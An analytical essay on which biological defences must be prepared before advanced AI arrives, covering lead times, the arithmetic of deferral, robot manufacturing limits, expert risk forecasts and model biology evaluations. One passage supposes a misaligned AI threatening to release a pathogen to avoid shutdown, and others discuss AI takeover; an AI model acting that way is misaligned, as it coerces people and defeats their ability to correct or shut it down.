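# Preparing early for emerging technological threats: which defences cannot wait for AI

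## Why some preparations cannot be left to later AI

An AI system of the near future may be able to design a vaccine in a day, but 40 million masks will be in storage when a new virus spreads only if somebody has already ordered them, paid for the warehouse and decided which hospitals receive them. Other defences against new technologies also need early preparation, to different degrees. Vaccine factories, air filters in buildings, laws on the sale of synthetic DNA and replacement encryption for internet traffic all take years to put in place.

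The *lead time* of a defence is the time from the decision to prepare until the defence works at the scale needed. *Warning time* is the time between the first reliable sign of a threat and the moment it can do harm. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, a government that waits for the sign will be late, however well it then performs. *Deferral* means leaving a preparation undone now in the expectation that later AI will do it faster or better. Deferral can be reasonable, because AI has improved so quickly that much careful work from three years ago now looks unnecessary, and money spent on such work cannot be spent on anything else. The difficulty is deciding which preparations it suits.

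### How epidemics grow and what slows them

If each infected person infects, on average, more than one other, the number of infections doubles at a roughly steady interval until people change their behaviour or the virus runs short of people to infect. With a doubling time of *d* days, *N* infections become *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. If 100 infections double every three days, they become about 100,000 after a month and, if nothing slows the spread, about 100 million after two. A health service that notices the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 gains between six and seven doublings, or about 20 days. Those days are much more useful to a country that has already stockpiled supplies than to one that has yet to order them.

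Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out the main defences in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Monitoring for pathogens gives more warning of an outbreak. Without it there may be no warning at all. Snyder-Beattie says HIV had circulated for well over 50 years before anyone discovered it in the 1980s. Masks and clean indoor air keep pathogens out of people's lungs, whichever pathogen is spreading. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, measures that block more than two-thirds of those infections make the outbreak shrink. Medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) offer the lasting way out, but most have to fit a particular pathogen, so they tend to come last. Snyder-Beattie therefore describes the other defences as a way of gaining time for the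 medical ones. In 2020 the United States could gain less time than it needed, because its Strategic National Stockpile, the federal emergency reserve, held too few N95 masks even for essential workers.

### The argument for waiting

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse reject a general rule of leaving preparation to later AI, but they state the case for it fairly. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, producing new weapons among other things. A sceptic could answer that many of the resulting dangers will arise only after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the superintelligence is misaligned, so that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, it will take over and any stockpiles people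 have built will make no difference. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the remaining problems better than they could on their own. On this argument, the only preparation worth making now is work on alignment.

This argument is attractive partly because it seems to need no probabilities. If early preparation is worth nothing on either branch, it does not matter how likely each branch is. Anyone who wants to resist the argument therefore has to show that early preparation has value on at least one branch, or that some period belongs to neither.

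MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that the sceptic is often right. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, for example, there is limited point in paying people to search for candidate drugs by hand. Their extra effort helps only until the AI arrives, after which it will find far more candidates than they did. The example is a good one because a molecule that an AI finds in 2029 is as useful that year as one that a chemist found in 2026.

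MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes, two writers on AI risk, for the all-or-nothing picture behind this view. Clatterbuck and Moran, in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, a critique from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, report that people at an effective altruism conference often voiced the view as a doubt about their own work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* takes a related position. It names handing almost everything over to AIs as one of the main strategies for handling AI risk, including the management of "exogenous risks", a category broad enough to include a pandemic. Redwood's subject is transferring decisions, not postponing work, but it is easy to move from the first idea to the second. An AI that takes charge of a country's pandemic response would still have to start with the factories and warehouses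 people had already built.

Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, offers a milder version in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026). He tells funders to ask what will hold their field back once science moves very fast, and to pay for work on that, rather than to stop. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, for instance, work on regulation looks more valuable than it did before. Conrad is addressing funders outside catastrophic risk, but his advice is easy to apply within it, where it would move money from the search for drug candidates to the trials and factories that candidates need.

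### When the argument fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several conditions under which leaving preparation to later AI goes wrong. They were writing about many dangers, from coups to the settlement of space, and some of the conditions fit biological threats better than others.

The plainest reason is that the threat may come before the AI that could manage it. Biology is a strong example. Richard Moulange, speaking to 80,000 Hours, described AI-designed genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, which differed from anything known in nature and worked in the laboratory. According to *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, a 2026 post by the organisers of a training programme, an attacker with AI help might design a new pathogen in weeks, while getting respirators to a country's critical workers takes months and installing air filtration takes years.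 The post addresses both branches of the sceptic's dilemma, observing that we are "in neither of those worlds yet", and puts the dangerous period somewhere in the next 3 to 15 years. Since the organisers were recruiting and give no model behind those numbers, the range is little more than informed opinion.

Even if AI becomes able to design a pathogen and its vaccine at the same time, the vaccine will take more work to deploy. It needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, whereas a contagious pathogen copies itself and is spread by the people it infects. The long run looks better for the defender. Snyder-Beattie points out that germs cannot get through walls or good filters, and the fellowship post credits Carl Shulman with the idea that AI-driven industry could eventually give whole populations the protection of a top-security laboratory. Deferring preparations would be much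 easier to justify if that industry already existed.

The chance to deal with a threat may also come well before the threat itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main examples are legal precedents. Countries are settling norms on autonomous weapons now, and the two expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement will by then have stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They also argue that while neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead in AI, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Little of this applies to masks or vaccines. Vaccine-sharing agreements may be a partial exception, since they are presumably easier to sign before anyone knows whose factories will have the doses, but this is a minor consideration compared with the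 others.

Biology does have one preparation that cannot be left to later AI, which is agreeing on limits to research into mirror bacteria. Such bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. No one has made any. Most of the scientists who once hoped to make them now oppose doing so, and Snyder-Beattie guesses that this taboo has cut the risk by a factor of two to four. Researchers have not yet agreed how far short of a whole organism the work should stop. Agreeing on this is far easier before the components exist, because a later agreement, even one drafted by a very wise AI, could not erase the knowledge of how to build them.

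Time lags are another reason to prepare early, and they matter most for physical defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate them with people and institutions: treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and a minister who has not learned the background before a crisis may not have time to learn it during one. In a footnote, they add that in 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, infections grow 32-fold in 15 days.

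Manufacturing lags can be worse. Snyder-Beattie estimates that if mirror bacteria spread and the United States used all its antibiotic production to protect people, including what now goes to farms, there would be enough for perhaps 10% of the population. The drugs already exist, but the country could not make enough of them. Clatterbuck and Moran make a similar point about HIV, where excellent treatments did not protect patients when the United States withdrew money and clinics. They cite an estimate of 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

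The drug example involves two kinds of step. The search for a molecule is a *compressible step*, one that more or better thinking can shorten. A trial in patients is mostly a *fixed-duration step*, whose length depends largely on biology, construction, law or the calendar. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computational biology. Deferring the search is therefore consistent with building the trial network now.

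However, a long lead time does not justify starting every slow project early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that strategies which take long to pay off are worth most if advanced AI is further away. A defence that takes ten years to build does nothing against a threat that arrives in four. Conrad puts at least an even chance on transformative AI within one to six years, and Snyder-Beattie thinks a crash programme could put the main biological defences in place in about two and a half years. On those figures, the programme would finish in time in many scenarios, but not in those where transformative AI arrives soonest.

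The last condition is that early work can change when AI help arrives, what it is like and who gets it. The argument about timing is strong in biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting good data in a field now so that developers can train useful systems for it sooner. They also warn that procurement and privacy rules may keep officials from using the best models when they most need them. A health agency can address both the data and the rules before an outbreak. Some of the data is impossible to collect later. An AI in 2030 cannot analyse sewage samples that no laboratory kept in 2027, and without a record of what is normal it will have more trouble detecting what is new. Biology complicates the question of who gets the help. MacAskill and Moorhouse generally favour wide access to advanced AI because narrow access concentrates power, but they make an exception for dangerous knowledge,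 such as how to design bioweapons.

### Objections, and the case of misaligned AI

The most persistent critic in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper (2025) was Greg Colbourn, who defended the pessimistic branch of the dilemma. He argued that nobody has shown that people can align or control a superintelligence even in principle, so takeover is the default outcome and the other challenges will never come up. Moorhouse replied that a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the other preparations, but couples don't spend their whole budget on car safety. Colbourn found the comparison absurd because crashes are rare. He suggested instead a wedding where one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list think is a death trap.

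Their disagreement is more about numbers than the analogies suggest. Moorhouse imagined one person who puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another who puts it at 1%. If effort is equally productive in both kinds of work, the first should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. The first should value work that pays off only when there is no takeover 40/99, or about 0.4, times as highly as the second does. Colbourn, whose own estimate is about 90%, redid the calculation and got 0.1. That is a large reduction, but it still leaves the work with well above zero value, and the original argument holds only if the value is zero.

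Colbourn also replied that the only way to avoid takeover is to stop building superintelligence, and that stopping would make the other work redundant. That may be true of work on space law, but it looks wrong for biology. A moratorium would leave in place the AI models that people can already download, natural pandemics, and the offensive biological weapons programmes that the US State Department believes Russia and North Korea are running. It would also remove the later AI on which deferral relies, so someone who expects a moratorium to succeed has more reason to buy masks now.

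A commenter raised a different objection with Clatterbuck and Moran, that AI work may matter more than other work even if it doesn't change the value of that other work. Clatterbuck and Moran had set that question aside, and it has no general answer. For biological defence, the answer depends heavily on how few people work on it. The fellowship post quotes an estimate that around 160 people work full-time on the biological risks that could threaten human survival, perhaps fewer than 30 of them on these layers of defence. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, another forum post, reports that the field has a plan and money but lacks people who can run large projects. Snyder-Beattie, who puts the risk of extinction from biology at 1% to 3%, thinks such neglect can make the work competitive with AI work even for someone who puts the risk from AI at 30%.

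Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that advanced AI removes 50% to 90% of the value of other work rather than all of it. Clatterbuck and Moran agreed that the prospect of AI help can greatly reduce the value of many projects, but they rejected a standard discount because AI can also raise it. One of their examples was controlling the ingredients for biological weapons. As long as attackers mainly lack knowledge, such controls help only somewhat. If AI supplies that knowledge, the controls become much more important.

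Biological defences might also help against a misaligned AI. Such a system would have a reason to favour biological weapons, because disease cannot hurt it, and it might threaten to release a pathogen to avoid being shut down. Snyder-Beattie suggests that good defences would provide *deterrence by denial*, discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed rather than by threatening retaliation. If most people have a respirator and a filtered room, the AI gains less from the threat.

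The strength of this suggestion depends on what else the AI can do. If defences blocked a biological attack, a superintelligence with several ways to overpower people would choose another, and the fellowship post concedes that biological defence could be irrelevant against such a system. The suggestion is more persuasive for moderately capable systems, for which a pathogen might be the only realistic way to attack at scale. People are likely to face these systems first, in the same years when human attackers with AI help are the main worry, and the same masks and filters would protect against both.

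## Working out how long a preparation takes, and how much AI could shorten it

To decide whether to wait for better AI, planners need to know how much of a defence's lead time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for cells to grow, machines to arrive or a minister to sign. They often give the lead time as a single figure, such as three years, which is little help because, with better AI, one three-year project might shrink to a few weeks while another might hardly change.

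### Sorting the steps

Most preparations consist of the same few kinds of step. Nearly all of these involve both thinking and waiting, so it is safer to separate the two within each step than to label the whole step as one or the other.

| Step | What more or better thinking can shorten | What sets the rest of its length |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nearly all of it | The rounds of testing between one design and the next |
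| Experiment | Choosing experiments, reading results | The growth of cells and animals |
| Human trial | Writing the protocol, analysing the data | Finding participants, then following them |
| Approval | Preparing and checking the application | Notice periods, hearings, officials' reading time |
| Procurement | Specifications, comparison of bids | Budget years, bidding periods, suppliers' order books |
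| Construction | Drawings, schedules | Curing, delivery of machines, commissioning |
| Installation | Surveys, routes for the crews | The number of buildings and the number of crews |
| Training | Course material, individual tutoring | How fast people learn, and when they can leave their usual work |
| Data collection | Choosing samples, analysing them | The calendar |

Trials take time because investigators have to find enough participants and then follow each one until the treatment could have made a difference. If a disease scars the lungs over a year, a few weeks of observation will not reveal whether a drug slows the scarring. The length of a vaccine trial that relies on natural infections also depends on how quickly people are catching the disease. If the trial needs *E* infections among *N* participants, and a fraction *a* of them catch the disease each month, it takes about *E*/(*N*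 × *a*) months. A trial that needs 150 infections among 30,000 participants would take about one month if 0.5% of them catch the disease each month, and about ten months if 0.05% do.

Concrete gains strength as the cement reacts with water, and engineers conventionally test it at 28 days, though special mixes harden sooner. Waiting for equipment and then commissioning the finished plant, which means running it until it works reliably, usually takes more time. A vaccine factory normally has to produce several good batches in a row before a regulator accepts its product, and the cells in each batch need time to grow.

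The minimum time for approval and procurement, by contrast, comes largely from rules, which a legislature can change in advance, and from how fast officials can read and decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where technology moves at its usual speed but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Training is also limited by human speed, since nurses won't learn to fit a respirator ten times faster just because AI sped up its design.

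Data collection is the hardest part to shorten. A monitoring programme that needs to know what an ordinary winter looks like has to take samples through at least one winter.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Let *F* be the total fixed time in a project, *C* the compressible time at today's speed, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up the compressible work. If the steps run one after another, the project takes

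*T* = *F* + *C*/*s*.

If 12 months of a 36-month project are compressible, a tenfold speed-up of those months shortens the project to 24 + 1.2 = 25.2 months, and an unlimited speed-up shortens it to 24. The tenfold speed-up therefore saves 10.8 months, and going beyond it can save at most another 1.2. This relation is known as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence.

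Now suppose the tenfold speed-up is some months away and the managers decide to wait for it. If they wait *w* months, they finish after *w* + 25.2 months, whereas starting today without AI would take 36. Waiting more than 10.8 months therefore makes them finish later than if they had started today. In general, the limit is *C*(1 − 1/*s*), where *C* is the compressible time and *s* is the speed-up, and it never exceeds *C* even for infinitely fast AI. The limit doesn't depend on the fixed time, so it is the same for a ten-year project as for a three-year project if both have 12 compressible months.

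The comparison still understates the advantage of starting now, because a team that starts today can adopt the AI when it arrives. How much the team gains by starting depends on the order of the work. Suppose the design comes first and the AI arrives after six months. The early team then does its remaining six months of design in 0.6 months and finishes the project at 30.6 months, while a team that waited finishes at 31.2. Six months of design work has saved about 18 days, so deferring it looks sensible, especially if designers are scarce. Suppose instead that the fixed work can come first, as it can when a project opens with clearing a site or recording a baseline. The early team then finishes at 25.2 months and the late one still finishes at 31.2, so waiting delays completion by the full six months.

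The formula assumes that steps run in sequence. Real projects overlap them, and the finishing date then depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which project managers call the critical path. If all 12 months of design can overlap with the 24 months of fixed work, the project takes 24 months with or without AI, and any wait delays it by the full length of the wait. If only 8 of the 12 can overlap, the project takes 28 months today and 24.4 with the tenfold speed-up, and the longest wait worth considering falls from 10.8 months to 3.6. Overlap never increases the time that faster thinking saves and usually reduces it. Overlap can also waste money, because a government that builds a factory before a trial is finished may find that the product doesn't work.

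There is a more serious weakness in the formula, which is that *F* may not stay put. Development often goes in rounds of designing something, testing it and designing it again. With *n* rounds, each containing *f* months of testing and *c* months of design, the total becomes

*T* = *n*(*f* + *c*/*s*).

Suppose a project needs four rounds, each with three months of design and six months of testing, for a total of 36 months. If AI makes design ten times faster, the project takes 25.2 months, and the 24 months of testing seem to set a minimum. But if the AI's designs are so good that two rounds are enough, the project takes only 12.6 months. For any step that seems fixed, a planner therefore needs to know both how long one repetition lasts and how many the project needs. AI may do little to shorten each repetition but greatly reduce the number needed.

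### A program and a drug

The speed-up is easiest to see in software. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes rewriting Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, in another programming language. The original had 535,496 lines. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude at once, some writing code and others checking it for faults. The new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days, at a cost of around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so the estimate comes from an interested party, but even if the engineers would have needed only six months, the work went about 16 times faster with AI.

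The job suited AI unusually well because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that the change did not affect. The tests could reveal mistakes by copies of Claude quickly and cheaply. Developers of a new vaccine have no such suite and must rely on trials instead.

Even in Bun's case, part of the work went more slowly. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May but did not yet trust it enough for a full release. Eleven rounds of security review followed, along with repairs to 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. On 8 July the new version was still available only as a preview, though Anthropic had been using it in one of its own products since June. The 55 days between those dates belong in *F*. If a version written by hand had needed the same trial period, the work would have taken 420 days by hand and 66 with AI, a speed-up of about six instead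 of 33.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports a slower case, in which three engineers directing AI produced about a million lines in five months, with no existing code to copy. The two projects used different models, so they are not strictly comparable, but this one was probably slower partly because people had to decide what the new program should do.

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is at the other extreme. The disease gradually stiffens the lungs with scar tissue. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the company needed 18 months to identify the drug candidate and had completed the first tests in people 30 months after it began looking for a target. Once a candidate exists, "you're moving with the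 speed of traffic," the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

Insilico's schedule for the final trial runs from a first patient in September 2026 to approval in September 2030. (Proffitt's article prints 2025 for the first patient, evidently a slip, since the company announced the trial only in July 2026.) The 48 months divide as follows:

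- 26 months to enrol 320 patients
- 12 months to follow the last of them
- 1 month to obtain initial results
- 3 months to prepare the application
- 6 months for the regulator's review

AI could plausibly eliminate most of the work on the results and the application, which would save four months at best. It can't shorten enrolment, but more money could. With about 50 hospitals taking part, each enrols roughly one patient every four months, so doubling the number of hospitals might save 13 months if the new ones recruited equally well. The same is true of installation, because a second crew can fit filters in a second building, but more money can't shorten the year of follow-up.

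Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so approval in 2030 would come almost eleven years later. If an AI had found the molecule instantly, approval would come about 18 months sooner.

AI could still shorten such a trial by designing a better drug. The number of patients needed to tell a real effect from chance rises with the inverse square of the effect's size, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients who took 60 milligrams once a day in the earlier trial could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks. That arm had only 18 patients, which is one reason to run a larger trial. If a future AI designed a drug with twice the effect, the same test would need about 80 patients instead of 320, and enrolment at the planned rate would take six and a half months instead of 26. Regulators might insist on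 more patients anyway, to catch side effects.

Rentosertib treats a slow disease and was not developed in an emergency, so its timeline is close to the slowest a pandemic planner would face. COVID-19 vaccines took far less time. As with rentosertib, planners can still ask whether thought, money or a change in the rules could remove each month from the schedule.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

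In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei asks what else runs short when intelligence becomes plentiful. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and would gain little by hiring more pilots. Amodei heads Anthropic and has an obvious interest in AI's promise, which makes his list of limits more telling.

It names five. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at a fixed rate and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where even clever theorists cannot choose between theories until someone builds a bigger accelerator. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Human constraints include laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth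 is the laws of physics, which no AI can break.

The list helps with preparation because each limit calls for a different remedy. People can collect missing data and amend slow rules now, without AI. Complexity mostly affects the number of rounds of testing, because a designer who cannot predict how a body will react has to try things and see. The speed of the outside world determines how long each round takes, and it is the most fixed of the limits.

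Amodei draws an optimistic conclusion from this, that powerful AI might make the great discoveries of biology at least ten times faster and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Amodei thinks a hundredfold acceleration is much less likely, because a century of progress in one year would require animal experiments and new laboratory equipment to work the first time. Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow in large part because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. On this view, a drug that works very well could go from start to finish in about a year, though that is still a long time in an epidemic that doubles every few days.

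Amodei also expects the limits to loosen over time, since AI might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help to reform the trial system. His follow-up essay, the subject of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, covers the dangers of AI. Those dangers make the order of events more important, because a limit that loosens in 2035 would not help against a pathogen released in 2030.

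One commentator in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks the essay gives the limits too much weight, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round most of them. This seems right as a point about what is possible, but a planner has to judge whether somebody will find a shortcut and put it into use before the defence is needed. Being unable to rule out a shortcut is a poor reason not to build a stockpile.

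MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that human drug trials and experiments that must be done one after another are hard to speed up, but they still expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their first reason is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science can advance quickly even if medicine doesn't advance at all. That may be true of technology as a whole, but the arrival of a particular vaccine depends on the slowest chain of steps in its own development.

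Their other reasons bear more directly on lead times. Researchers could replace some experiments with simulations and get more from data they already have. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of AI research to choosing the most informative ones, and then running many of them at once. These methods would reduce *n*, the number of rounds, which could take years off drug development. They would help much less with stockpiling masks, because hardly any rounds remain and most of the time goes on manufacturing and transport.

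### Whether robots would shorten the fixed steps

Building factories, warehouses and filters seems slow partly because people do the work. If AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies, construction and manufacturing might speed up along with design, which would move much of *F* into *C*.

Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every kind of remote work would also have the skills to operate machinery, and that the hardware is already good enough. By Binder's figures, a robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces one worker at $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Once machines can make the machines that replace workers, the supply of workers no longer limits growth.

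The estimate of how fast such an economy could grow is based on US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and on tables of the equipment each industry holds. In the standard model of this kind, *x* is the list of every industry's output, *A* gives the inputs used up per unit of output, including the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the equipment required per unit of output. If the economy reinvests all the output that is not used up, then *x* = *Ax* + *gBx*, where *g* is the fastest rate at which all industries can expand together. For example, if $100 worth of machines produces $70 worth of additional machines a year, after all costs, and the new machines are put to use immediately, the stock doubles in about a year.

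Binder finds roughly that rate for a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods. The doubling time remains well under two years when construction delays are included, and is 20 months if the economy reinvests only half its output. None of this requires new inventions. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times of a week. They divide the process into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without human help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

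If this is even roughly right, the "fixed" times are fixed only for the next few years. A ten-year construction programme planned today would look very odd in a world where industry doubles every year.

The argument is much weaker for the period in which a country would first need its defences, because annual doubling describes an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, total output will take several years to double and electricity generation about four. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, since people will have to help build the first capable robots. Early in the boom, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive before they become cheap. A health ministry that had postponed building a mask factory until robots could help might then have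 to bid against robot manufacturers for the same builders.

A shortage of workers is also not the main reason that factories take so long. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 very large factories. About 40,000 workers could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, which is a small workforce for any large country. Yet even with unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months in China, because someone has to install precision equipment, test it and develop the production process. In most Western countries the same factory takes two years or more. Concrete and machinery are the same everywhere, so they can hardly explain the difference of over a year. A government could start reducing that difference today, without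 waiting for robots.

### How long the gap could last

Once AI can help design a biological threat, three periods must pass before robots have built defences against it at scale. The first lasts until AI can control robots well enough for general physical work. In the second, manufacturers make those robots in large numbers. In the third, the robots build and deliver the defences.

Nobody has a good estimate of the first interval. Binder considers current systems far from able to do all human cognitive work, and says no one knows whether such AI will come in 2030 or 2050. Designing a molecule requires no physical work, so AI could become useful to an attacker well before it can do physical jobs such as installing air ducts.

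There is better evidence on the second. Manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière estimated how many the world could be making each year by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to attract almost unlimited demand. When they extrapolated from earlier surges, such as American tank production in the Second World War, they got 10 to 30 million. When they counted factories and components instead, 1.5 to 3 million looked clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well.

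The second method gives lower figures because it includes delays that a growth curve smooths over. Much of 2028 would be spent building factories. Robots also need precision gears at their joints, and current output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Anyone estimating the lead time of masks or vaccines would do well to use both methods and take the longer answer seriously. Wartime experience suggests the same caution, since the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge sums of public money and an urgent military need.

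Building the robots takes three years and the first factories they build take another six to nine months, for a total of about three and a half years, plus the first interval, however long that is. This estimate could be too high, because Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build robots and assume that ordinary human managers run everything. Governments could also send the first machines to the most urgent work. Halving the estimate to allow for all this is a guess, but it would still leave nearly two years, and the gap would lengthen again if capable robots arrived late.

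If people began the 36-month project in the earlier example on the day the gap opened, and used no AI, they would finish about six months before a gap of three and a half years closed. But a country that expects to take ten years to put better filters in all its buildings could have robots for more than half that time, so it would make sense to fit hospitals and power stations first and leave ordinary offices for later.

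## Estimating when the threat will arrive

A planner needs to compare a defence's lead time with the date the threat will arrive. A biological threat has at least three such dates. The first is first feasibility, when a leading laboratory could do the dangerous thing at all. The second is when a well-funded group, such as a state weapons programme, could do it by hiring specialists and buying equipment. The third is when a few people with little money or training could do it. This third date probably matters most for defences that protect whole populations, because it adds the most people who might want to cause harm, and threats of retaliation deter them less than they deter governments.

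The dates also depend on whether attackers want to copy a known pathogen or design a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two relevant thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It passes the higher one if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but, with some uncertainty, not the higher one. It had reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5 three months earlier, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the second conclusion as much less clear than for previous models, and adds that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. AI may therefore give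 beginners useful help with known weapons before it can replace the specialists that expert teams need to develop new ones, so the threat from better-funded attackers will not necessarily arrive first.

None of these is the date of an attack, since somebody also has to want to attack and then succeed. Forecasters therefore often estimate the yearly probability of an attack. If that probability is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one attack in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

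### Asking experts

The main estimates of this kind come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which reports a 2025 survey. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI acquired various abilities. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

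The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at working out why laboratory experiments had failed. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower estimate and about 14% at the higher one.

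Safeguards made almost as large a difference. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert estimated the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required the leading models to stay closed, companies protected them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The lower estimate does not apply if strong models are also free to download, even if companies have good safeguards.

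Surveys of this sort measure informed opinion, which in this case was wrong about timing. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates AI models for biological risk, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Anyone who had planned around the median date would have expected at least five more years than they had.

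The conditional estimates also look unreliable. The experts' answers implied that the risk would be 1.5% once AI had passed the virology test. Some months after AI passed it, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panel was different and the definition of the outbreak was slightly wider, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people expect to be more alarmed by a future result than they are when it comes. The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so a planner who quotes only the median hides nearly all of that disagreement.

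### Testing the models

Evaluators can find out what a model knows much faster than what people would do with it. The test in the survey, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), poses practical problems that come up in virology experiments, and experts average 21.6% on it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model scores about 61%, only about three percentage points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It does equally well on a revised version of the test that makes it harder to guess answers by shortcuts. Compared with its predecessor, the new model did slightly better on a test about human pathogens and worse on two others, in molecular biology and in highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio found no distinct step change. Its scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge and not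 the help an ordinary user could get from it.

A model's knowledge helps an attacker only if the attacker can get it out. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. A benchmark score may therefore overstate what a novice could achieve today, but some of that gap would close if people learned to use existing models better.

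Designing a new threat also takes originality and judgement, which are harder to score. Anthropic has had teams of specialists and others write plans with a model's help, then asked experts to grade them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, the company's latest model, released in November. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken the teams 15 working days without it, while the equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 8.4 days. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at recognising which ideas are new or which technical details matter.

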